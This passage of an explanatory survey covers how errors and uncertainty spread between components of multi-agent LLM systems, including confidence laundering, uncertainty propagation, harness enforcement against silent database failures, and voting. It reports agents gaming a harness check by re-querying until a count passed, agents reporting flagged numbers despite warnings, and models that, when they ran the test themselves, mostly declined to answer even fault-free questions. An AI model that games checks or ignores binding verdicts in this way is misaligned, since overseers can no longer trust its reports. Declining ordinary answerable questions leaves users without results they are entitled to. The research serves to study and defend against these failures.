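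Jamshidi and colleagues divide the last score by the first and call the result, 0.644, an amplification factor. It compares all the unsupported content at the start and end of one run, so it measures something different from the 0.54 in the example of three agents, where REPA follows the effect of one planted change by comparing two runs. If the second agent corrects one false claim and invents another of equal weight, the factor stays at 1 and the chain appears to have passed the original error on unchanged.

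## What should one component tell the next about its uncertainty?

Some errors would spread less if components reported how uncertain each result is. An orchestrator that receives only the answers has to treat doubtful and reliable ones alike, so it will check either too many or too few.

### What a confidence value is worth

Suppose half of a specialist's answers are 95% likely to be right and the other half are 55% likely to be right. Using a wrong answer causes a loss of 10. A check causes a loss of 1 and always finds and corrects an error. The orchestrator should therefore check any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right, because using it unchecked has an expected loss of more than 1.

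If the orchestrator knows only that the answers are 75% reliable on average, it should check all of them, at a cost of 1 per task. With an accurate confidence value for each answer, it can use the reliable half unchecked, at an expected cost of 0.5 each, and check only the weak half. The average cost is then

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$$

But if the specialist reports 95% confidence for every answer and the orchestrator relies on that figure, no answers get checked. A quarter of them are wrong, and the cost rises to 2.5 per task, much higher than if the specialist had reported no confidence at all.

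| The specialist reports | The orchestrator checks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence values | Everything | 1.00 |
| 75% for every answer | Everything | 1.00 |
| 95% for the strong half, 55% for the weak half | The weak half | 0.75 |
| 99% for the strong half, 91% for the weak half | Nothing | 2.50 |
| 95% for every answer | Nothing | 2.50 |

A component that reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the orchestrator decide which answers to check, and records of past answers can't fix that. Reports of 99% and 91% are more useful even though they are badly calibrated, because they separate the strong answers from the weak ones. An orchestrator with records of past answers could learn that those reported at 91% are right only 55% of the time, which would reduce its loss to 0.75.

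The signal has to separate the two groups quite well to be useful. If the specialist puts a share $m$ of each half in the wrong group, the loss is $0.75 + 2m$. If it misplaces more than one answer in eight, checking everything gives a lower loss.

### How doubt disappears in a handoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that ordinary handoffs inevitably lose information about the sender's uncertainty. For example, an agent choosing among three search queries might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case, and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. It sends the same query both times, so neither the receiver nor any test based only on the query can distinguish a firm choice from a near tie.

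They call it "confidence laundering" when a shaky decision becomes a well-formed query, a complete table or a fluent sentence, and the next component takes the tidy form as a sign of reliability. In one of their examples, a user asks which country the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born in. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. A search agent might notice this but report only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both statements are true, but the orchestrator has no reason to ask which composer the user meant.

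The receiver can instead estimate the uncertainty itself. Shi and colleagues accept that this is useful and often necessary, but point out that it can't recover what the sender knew. Their proof assumes the receiver sees only the query or answer. A real orchestrator also has the user's question, its own knowledge and sometimes the sources, so one that already knew of both composers would spot the problem without being told. The receiver's estimate is least reliable when only the sender saw the relevant evidence, which is common when an orchestrator delegates a search.

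Shi and colleagues tested how well different messages preserve information about a model's uncertainty. They used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, with questions from HotpotQA and a web search tool. The model answered each question 20 times. They grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question "uncertain" if the answers were widely spread. A separate program then tried to predict the label from the information a receiver might get. The ranking score in the table measures how well the program rated uncertain questions above certain ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

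| Information passed on | Ranking score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a verbal description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The share of correct labels is less impressive than it looks. In a set of 600 questions, about 79% counted as uncertain. If the test questions had a similar mix, a program that always predicted "uncertain" would have done as well as the one with the verbal description.

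The result also doesn't show that a single number is too simple to convey this kind of doubt. The label is itself a summary of how widely the 20 answers were spread, so a receiver given that summary could have predicted the label perfectly. The score used in the experiment was a poor substitute for it. Computing a better score might have required all 20 answers, though, whereas the internal states are available after one.

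More importantly, the label measures how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. The test also checks only whether uncertainty can be detected, so it doesn't show that a receiver would make better decisions. In a separate comparison, several models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, but a signal that lowered their confidence in every answer could have the same effect.

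### What a message can carry

A sender can express doubt in several ways, which differ in what they preserve and what they cost.

| Signal | What it preserves | What it costs | Does it work between models from different makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | How likely an error is, but not why | A few tokens | Yes, but each model needs its own calibration |
| Verbal caveat | The doubts that the sender mentions | A sentence or two | Yes, but the wording can change the effect |
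| Several candidate answers | The alternatives | Extra sampling and a longer message | Yes |
| Evidence with its source | The basis for the answer | Space in the receiver's context, and time to read it | Yes, if the receiver can open the source |
| Kind of doubt | What might resolve it | A label, and the work of finding the cause | Yes, if both use the same labels |
| Internal states | Hesitation that the text leaves out | Access to the model's internals, and a way to read them | Rarely |

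From a probability of 60% on the composer question, the orchestrator could infer that it should be careful, but not what to do. It might search again and find the same two names. The caveat "the film had two composers" is more useful and takes little effort to include, but the orchestrator could drop it when later condensing the report. Shi and colleagues also warn that a caveat's effect depends on its phrasing.

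A list of candidate answers would make the choice explicit by giving Germany if the user means Zimmer and the United States if the user means Howard. Candidate answers can also prevent errors later in a chain. Suppose the first stage finds three possible interpretations of a sentence, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The most likely interpretation leads to answer A, while the other two lead to answer B. A system that passes on only the most likely interpretation will return A, although B has a 60% chance of being right.

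Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Programs for analysing text often ran in a pipeline, where one stage might identify the grammar of a sentence and the next would use it to work out who did what to whom. Each stage usually passed on only its best guess, so an early mistake affected every later stage. In *Solving the problem of cascading errors* (2006), Finkel, Manning and Ng treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities at one stage depend on those at another. Their program sampled from the possible labels at each stage, rather than keeping one guess, and looked for the best result overall. They reported useful gains in identifying who did what to whom and in judging whether one text follows from another.

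The same approach is harder to use with agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) points out that taking $k$ samples at every step of a $T$-step run requires about $k \times T$ model outputs. Twenty samples at each of 30 steps would require 600. Repeating a whole run may be impossible if the agent sends messages or deletes files, because the first attempt changes the conditions for the second.

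Evidence is the only form in the table that lets the receiver check the answer without relying on the sender's judgement of itself. The search agent could include the passage that names both composers, with a link to the page. A coding subagent could send its tests, which the harness can run again. In the scheduling experiment by Ao and colleagues, only the reviewer that could open the original records corrected the planner's mistakes. But including evidence makes the context longer, which a split system is often meant to avoid. A short answer with a precise source may be a reasonable compromise, since the orchestrator needs to open the source only when it wants to check the answer.

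The kind of doubt matters because different problems need different responses. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty, which the rent question can illustrate:

| Source of doubt | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The user may mean one-bedroom flats or all flats | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know the 2015 rent | Search, or pass the question to someone who knows |
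| Unreliable tool or source | Two websites give different current rents | Repeat the search or check another source |
| An earlier step | The price index may be for the wrong country | Go back and redo that step |
| Other agents | Three subagents agree, but all used the same page | Give their agreement less weight |

A probability of 60% could describe any of these cases. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help in any of them, and a second search wouldn't reveal which flats the user had in mind. To explain its doubt, the sender first has to find out why it is unsure, which Lin and colleagues list as an open problem because most estimators combine several sources of doubt in one score. But ordinary code can easily identify some causes. A harness can record that a page was blocked or a search returned nothing, without asking the model to assess the result.

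The sender's internal states might include doubts it never puts into words. Shi and colleagues describe three ways to pass these states on. A small program could convert them into a risk score, the system could turn them into a few extra input vectors for the receiver, or it could hand over part of the sender's internal memory directly. The last two require access to both models and a way to make their internal formats compatible, which usually rules out closed models from different companies. A risk score works between any models, but it is again a single probability, though perhaps a better one than the model would have stated. People also can't read internal states, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when someone may have to inspect them.

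### What is the number about?

Even an accurate signal can mislead if the receiver misunderstands it. Xia and colleagues argue that, besides a signal's value, a component needs to know what the signal refers to, what decision it can support, whose uncertainty it expresses and who should act on it. Systems often leave these details implicit, and they are most likely to be lost when the signal passes between components.

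Their review describes three ways this happens. In *semantic drift*, a signal's meaning changes when the system converts it to another form. For example, one component might turn a score that only ranks web pages into the words "high confidence", and the next might treat those words as a probability of 90%. In *object drift*, the system applies the number to something else. A search tool might give a 90% probability that a page is about local rents, and the orchestrator might take this as a 90% chance that the rent figure is right. In *role mismatch*, the system uses a signal for a decision that needs stronger evidence. A score good enough for choosing which of ten pages to read first may be much too weak for deciding whether to publish a figure without checking it.

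Structured results can lose information in a similar way. Suppose a subagent returns a table of ten rents, nine from official statistics and one from an old advertisement. Marking the advertised rent as doubtful would show the orchestrator which figure to check, while reporting 90% confidence in the whole table would not.

A more detailed signal helps only if the receiver can use it. Xia and colleagues point out that a simple score is easy to pass between components but carries little information about its scope, while ranges and structured reports keep more information but are harder to fit into an interface. An interval of 60% to 90% can show that the sender's estimate of its own reliability is imprecise. If the next component accepts only one number, someone has to choose whether to send 60%, 75% or 90%, and the information about that imprecision is lost.

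### Carrying doubt through several steps

An agent's answer usually depends on many steps. Multiplying the steps' confidence values to get an overall confidence can give the wrong result even if every value is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the real chance that both succeed is 50% if they both succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

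The worked example at the start avoided this problem by using conditional rates, but an agent's confidence in a step may not have such a clear meaning.

Overconfidence can be a bigger problem than dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its confidence in the answers to estimate each chain's chance of success. The average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains where errors clearly tended to occur together, overconfidence raised the estimated chance of success by about 47 percentage points and dependence added about 5. In most agent tasks, however, the steps would depend on each other much more than these questions did.

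*SAUP* (2024), short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, gives more weight to the steps that matter most. If $u_t$ is the uncertainty at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight of that step in its context, the total is

$$U = \sum_t w_t u_t$$

Suppose the agent in the rent example has an uncertainty of 0.1 when it finds the rents, 0.5 when it chooses a price index and 0.2 when it writes the paragraph. A wrong index would ruin the answer, so the weights for the three steps might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a weighted total of 0.35. If the agent were unsure about the writing (0.5) and fairly sure about the index (0.2), the total would be 0.20. A simple average would be the same in both cases.

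The method depends on good weights and good estimates for each step, and *SAUP* lists both as limitations. Training the weights requires labeling data by hand, which is expensive and may not work for very complex situations. Errors in the estimates for single steps carry over into the total.

*UProp* (2025) uses information theory instead of learned weights. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), it divides the uncertainty at each step into a part that comes from the current decision and a part inherited from earlier ones. If the agent was uncertain which price index to choose, its final figure should inherit that uncertainty, even if the agent had none about how to adjust the rents once it had an index.

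In the version that Lin and colleagues give, $\theta$ stands for what the model doesn't know, $a_t$ for its action at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ for everything that happened before, and $s_0$ for the starting point. The total is a sum over the steps:

$$I(\theta; a_1, \dots, a_T \mid s_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta; a_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how strongly an action depends on information the model lacks, given what has already happened. Nobody can observe $\theta$, so *UProp* samples alternative sequences of decisions and compares the actions the model would take in each. The method needs no hand-labelled weights, but the sampling takes a lot of computation.

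Both methods produce an estimate for the run as a whole, which could help a harness decide when to stop it. But Shi and colleagues note that recording uncertainty along the way, as this kind of method does, doesn't ensure that the next component receives it. The handoff has to include the estimate. In research on tools, Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that most methods use uncertainty to decide whether an agent should call a tool, and few deal with uncertainty about what the tool returns.

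### Which estimates work for agents?

Lin and colleagues tested some of the estimates that take the least computation on four combinations of model and task. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for documents, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B worked in ALFWorld, the simulated household, for up to 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and the probability that it would complete the whole task.

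The researchers compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. The table shows how well each estimate ranked successful runs above failed ones. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
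| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps in a run predicted success far better than the agent's own forecast did. Llama tended to give higher chances of success to runs that failed than to runs that succeeded. The number of steps was informative because successful runs usually ended early, while failing runs often continued to the limit. On HotpotQA, where most runs were about the same length, Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs clearly better than the number of steps did. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference could easily be due to chance.

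Gemini, the most capable of the four models, was badly calibrated. It answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but Gemini's calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. The next table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
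|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps, so it is very uncertain. Long runs are also more likely to be going wrong, and the agents didn't account for this enough. This suggests that a subagent's confident report deserves less trust from the orchestrator if the subagent needed unusually many steps. The harness can easily count the steps, whichever company made the model.

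A model can be overconfident about completing a task and underconfident about its current step. Late in its ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of completing the task by 42 points but underestimated the chance that its current step was correct by 31. A message that reports "80% confident" therefore needs to specify whether the 80% refers to the step or the task.

Calibration was fairly easy to improve with records of past runs. On HotpotQA, adjusting the stated probabilities to match past results reduced the calibration error for Qwen2.5-32B from 0.125 to 0.028. With as few as 25 labelled runs, such adjustments improved calibration about three quarters of the time. But they didn't make the agents better at telling good runs from bad ones. For Llama, the adjustment reduced the calibration error almost to zero by giving nearly every run the same low chance of success, which is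 the same problem as with the specialist that always reports 75%.

The argument about confidence laundering has a limit, because even a better handoff can only pass on doubts that the agent already has. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, both agents' stated confidence in their action averaged about 85% at the step where they first went wrong. Evidence, step counts and tool errors are useful partly because they don't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake.

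Lin and colleagues didn't test *SAUP* or *UProp*, which need trained weights or many sampled runs. None of the estimates they did test worked best on both tasks. The product of step confidences ranked runs most consistently, but its values were poor as probabilities. Before relying on an estimate, a developer would have to test it on the system's own tasks and compare it with the number of steps.

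### A place to put it

A specialist tool can report its uncertainty to the orchestrator only if the message format has room for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has no standard field for uncertainty in a tool's result. In the July 2026 version, a result can contain ordinary content, structured content, a result type, an error flag and additional metadata, according to GenMCP, a software library generated from the protocol's official definitions.

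The error flag is meant to let the model see that a call has failed and try to correct it, according to a comment in the protocol's Go implementation. But a silent error, such as half a table that looks complete, doesn't set the flag.

Developers can already add their own warnings. The official Model Context Protocol definitions let both sides attach extra information in the metadata field, and a tool can also put a warning in its ordinary content. But if a tool puts "confidence: 0.8" in the metadata, the receiving system's harness has to look for that entry and show it to the model. Two tools might also use "confidence" for different things, such as the relevance of a page and the probability that a figure is correct.

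A standard field would have to state what its number refers to and how the sender arrived at it, because a number alone would solve little. Preferably, it would also include the reason for the doubt and a link to the evidence. For the rent question, the subagent might usefully report that it found a current rent of 1,450 on the city's statistics page, that the figure covers flats of all sizes, and that it found no separate figure for one-bedroom flats. The orchestrator would then know what is missing, even without a probability.

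## What should decide whether a doubtful result is used?

When a database returns a count that looks too high, or a subagent reports a rent with a caveat, most systems let the orchestrator decide whether to use the value in the answer. A developer can instead have several agents attempt the step and vote, or write a rule into the harness that blocks any value that fails a test. Both alternatives take the decision away from the component with the most information about the task, so they need justification. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that gave the same warning signs to agents and to a harness.

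### A test that doesn't need the right answer

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied databases that ignore part of a request. For example, an agent might ask a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control, using a filter name that is slightly wrong in the documentation. Many databases ignore filters they don't recognise, so they would count all the tumour samples and return a reply that looks normal. Of 15 public research databases, 11 made at least one silent error of this general kind. The worst count, from the chemistry database ChEMBL, was 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

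Their system, SilentGuard, tests such a count with two extra queries. The samples that passed and the samples that didn't must add up to all the tumour samples. If $N$ is the count that the database returns, $A$ means "tumour" and $B$ means "passed", then

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose 90 of 120 tumour samples passed the quality filter. A working database returns 90 for the samples that passed, 30 for those that failed and 120 for all of them, so the first two counts add up to the third. A database that ignores the filter returns 120 each time, and the counts don't add up. This mismatch shows that the count is unreliable, but not that the right answer is 90. The test would also catch a database that adds one to every count, because 91 + 31 is 122, not 121. If a question has more conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one.

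Checking that the two parts add up to the total does not catch an error that affects all the queries in the same way. For example, if the database treats "batch 1" as including "batch 10", the parts still add up.

When a count fails the test, the harness repeats the request once. If the count fails again, it removes the number and adds an explanation before passing the result to the agent. The harness accepts only a count that passed the test as the final answer. If the agent offers any other count, the harness rejects it twice and then reports that the count can't be determined.

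### The same evidence, different deciders

Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked 36 questions about it. They gave the catalogue six kinds of fault, which recurred on every call. Seven open-weight models worked on the questions as single agents, so each one was in the position of an orchestrator that receives a tool's result. These are the average results with a fault present, except in the last column:

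| What the harness does when a count fails | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given | Correct when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no test) | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent, which has permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

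The agents' stated confidence averaged 1.00 in runs without a fault and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. But the agents still usually gave the doubtful number, so better uncertainty signals would not have been enough here.

Agents seem to give wrong answers partly because they are asked for a number and not told they can decline to give one. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The same instruction without the test left 73.3% wrong, since the agents had no reason to doubt any particular count. Even with the test, the instruction left between 0% and 59% wrong depending on the model, so a developer who switched models could lose most of the protection without changing the prompt. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave a wrong answer in more than 3.7% of runs.

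A further experiment tested the effects of evidence and enforcement separately. A language model judged each result with or without the counts from the extra queries. The harness then either passed the verdict to the agent as advice or enforced it. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| The judge sees | Verdict is advice | Harness enforces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the result | 71.7% | 70.8% |
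| The request, the result and the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The faulty replies contained no sign of a fault, so the judge could not detect one without the extra counts. With the extra counts, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but also 13.9% of the runs without a fault. When its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it had flagged. A model can therefore judge such results fairly well if it has evidence, but its verdict needs to be binding.

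It also mattered that SilentGuard removed the failed count. In one variant, the harness left that count visible but accepted only counts that had passed the test, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed, then reported that query's count. A rule for doubtful results therefore has to cover the ways an agent can get around the test.

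### Newer models and real databases

Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models made the same mistake. The next table shows their shares of wrong answers on the same questions.

| Model | No test | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

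On average, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Sol did well with a warning alone, so some models can be trusted with this decision if they receive the evidence. But with warnings, the three models' accuracy on fault-free questions fell from 92.1% to 71.8%, compared with 98.1% with SilentGuard. When the models had to run the test themselves, only 4.5% of their answers under faults were wrong, but they answered only 20.4% of the fault-free questions correctly, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. Dip and colleagues added these runs after their planned experiments and can't release the logs. They also tested no model from the GPT-6 generation.

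Another test used nine real databases and gave the agents documentation with one wrong filter name. The share of wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3% for the seven open-weight models and from 57.8% to 8.9% for the GPT-5.6 models. Most of this gain came from a much simpler rule than adding up counts, which rejects any request with a filter name that isn't on the database's published list. On its own, that rule left 21.0% of the open-weight models' answers wrong.

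The simple rule also led to many more correct answers. The open-weight models answered 69.5% of the questions correctly with SilentGuard, which includes the rule, compared with 3.5% without it. An agent that learns that its filter name is invalid can fix the name and ask again, but an agent that learns only that a count is unreliable often has nothing else to try. It is therefore better for a harness to turn a silent error into an explicit one before the request runs, if it can.

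In one test, the filter name was valid but the documentation gave the wrong date format, so checking the name didn't catch the error and every answer was wrong. SilentGuard has another check for this case, which changes the filter's value and looks at whether the count changes. With that check, the agent gave a wrong answer in 20.0% of cases, but a correct one in only 2.9%. It gave no number in the remaining 77.1%.

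### What abstaining costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers, including some correct counts. In one of the six faults, the database ignored the word "not". The original count was usually right, but the harness's query for the samples that did not pass returned a wrong count, so the two counts did not add up correctly.

Most tool calls in ordinary use are not faulty, so a fair estimate of the cost has to mix the two kinds. Dip and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without a test, agents would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. For 1,000 tasks, this works out as follows:

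| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 679 | 221 | 100 |
| SilentGuard | 648 | 22 | 330 |

SilentGuard gives 199 fewer wrong answers but leaves 230 more tasks unanswered, including about 31 that would have been answered correctly. Someone else has to resolve those unanswered tasks or do without the number. By these figures, the exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as having to resolve an unanswered task (230/199). A count that goes into a medical study easily meets that condition, but a rough figure in a message to a friend may not.

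In a split system, the orchestrator would receive the abstention first. If it can try another source, the abstention may do little harm. If it answers from memory instead, as orchestrators in the delegation experiments sometimes did with facts they could have looked up, the abstention turns back into a wrong answer. The agents in this study worked alone, so the results don't show how often that would happen.

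The harness can also repair the count by calculating it another way, but this worked well only on the six original faults, where 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. Dip and colleagues then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks with them, without a model. Automatic repair returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones, and withheld the other 122. All 53 wrong counts came from faults that its test couldn't detect. SilentGuard's 1.7% error rate therefore applies only to faults that the test covers, and its rate on the new faults was 24.5%.

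Some specialist results can't be tested exactly. An exact test was possible for 61 of 84 documented operations in 13 public databases, but usually not for looking up a single record by its ID. In a subagent's written report on rents, perhaps only the figures could be tested this way. The monitor by Kaynar and colleagues could recalculate such figures but couldn't detect missing ones. Testing with SilentGuard also increased the time per faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and almost tripled token use, though it didn't require an extra model to act as a judge.

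Asking the database again was no substitute. When the harness sent every request twice and used the second reply, 74.4% of the answers under faults were still wrong, because the fault was still there. On another benchmark, half of the silent faults affected only the first call. Repetition had a success rate of 60.4% on those faults, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard, but it also repeated bookings, payments and messages. A second attempt helps only if it can turn out differently from the first, and the same is true of voting.

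### A vote on every step

Voting can greatly reduce errors when the attempts are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

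Their system, MAKER, uses a new agent for every move. The agent receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Several agents attempt the same move, and ordinary code compares their answers. Voting continues until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes.

To see how often a vote goes wrong, suppose there are only two possible answers and each agent gives the right one with probability $p$. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it must contain $w + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The original sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of

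$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

This factor doesn't depend on $w$, so it is the same for every such pair. A win for the right answer is therefore more likely than a win for the wrong one by exactly this factor. Since one of them eventually wins, the probability of an error is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

For agents that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results:

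| Required lead $k$ | Errors per step | Average votes per step | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer and adds only about one attempt per step, so the lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the task's length. With a required lead of eight, even agents that are right only 90% of the time would have a 98% chance of completing a million steps.

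The two-answer assumption is cautious, because wrong votes are easier to beat when they split among several answers. But voting reduces errors only if the right answer is the most likely one. If agents choose the right one of two answers only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the error rate from 60% to 77%.

The steps also have to be small, because two agents that each make 100 moves agree only if all 100 match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with 99% accuracy per move and the same required lead, giving each agent 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much as giving each agent one. Giving each agent 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

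In the actual run, OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error. Its ordinary error rate was around one in a thousand, and at that rate the formula predicts success about 99.9% of the time. By contrast, earlier research found that single reasoning models usually fail when the puzzle has more than five or six disks.

The split system succeeded, but under unusually good conditions. The position of the disks tells the next agent everything it needs, so no information is lost in a handoff. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task in advance, so no orchestrator had to plan anything. They could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right moves, which a short ordinary program can calculate. The comparison with single models didn't use matching budgets. Meyerson and colleagues present the puzzle as a test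 of carrying out instructions and leave tasks that require new ideas to later work.

### When voters make the same mistake

The formula assumes that each vote is independent. Anchan and Sen use a simple model to show what happens otherwise. Take three voters who are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three of them are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

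Now suppose that in 30% of cases all three copy one shared draw, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that they vote independently in the rest. The majority's error rate becomes

$$0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.028 \approx 0.05$$

Voting still halves the error rate, but most of the remaining errors are now shared. Adding more voters pushes the rate of independent errors towards zero but leaves the 3% from shared errors.

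Even very rare shared mistakes matter over a million steps. In the example with 99% accuracy, suppose a shared draw decides one step in 10,000. On average, one of those 100 steps will be wrong, so the chance of finishing without an error is at most about 37%, however large a lead the system requires.

A rule in MAKER's harness discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. The rule had little effect on the overall error rate, but the first two votes on a move were both wrong much less often. A few moves were still difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

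A vote cannot correct a fault in a tool that every voter uses. If the catalogue ignores the quality filter, three agents that query it will all report 120, and the vote will be unanimous.

Using different models should make mistakes less similar, but the benefit is often small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and did the same with two related tests. The average correlation between the models' errors on the first test was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

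$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

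*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. The table compares the votes in both studies with the best single model.

| Test | Number of models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
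| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the best model, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. But it suggests that a developer with one clearly strong model shouldn't let weaker ones outvote it.

Agreement between two models is also weak evidence when one checks the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share $e$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability is

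$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

With $e = 0.1$, the chance that both models err is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36, the average measured between models from the same family when their verdicts were read from their internal states. For models from different families the correlation was 0.26, which still gives 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate would help more, lowering the chance to 2.0% even at the higher correlation. In the same experiments, pairing models from different families changed the rate of shared false acceptances by less than a percentage point, and sometimes raised it.

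They also tested for contradictions, in much the same way as SilentGuard. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, and the test can detect this without the correct answer. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so the test misses the error.

Choosing diverse voters seems to help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that two different agents could do as well as 16 identical ones.

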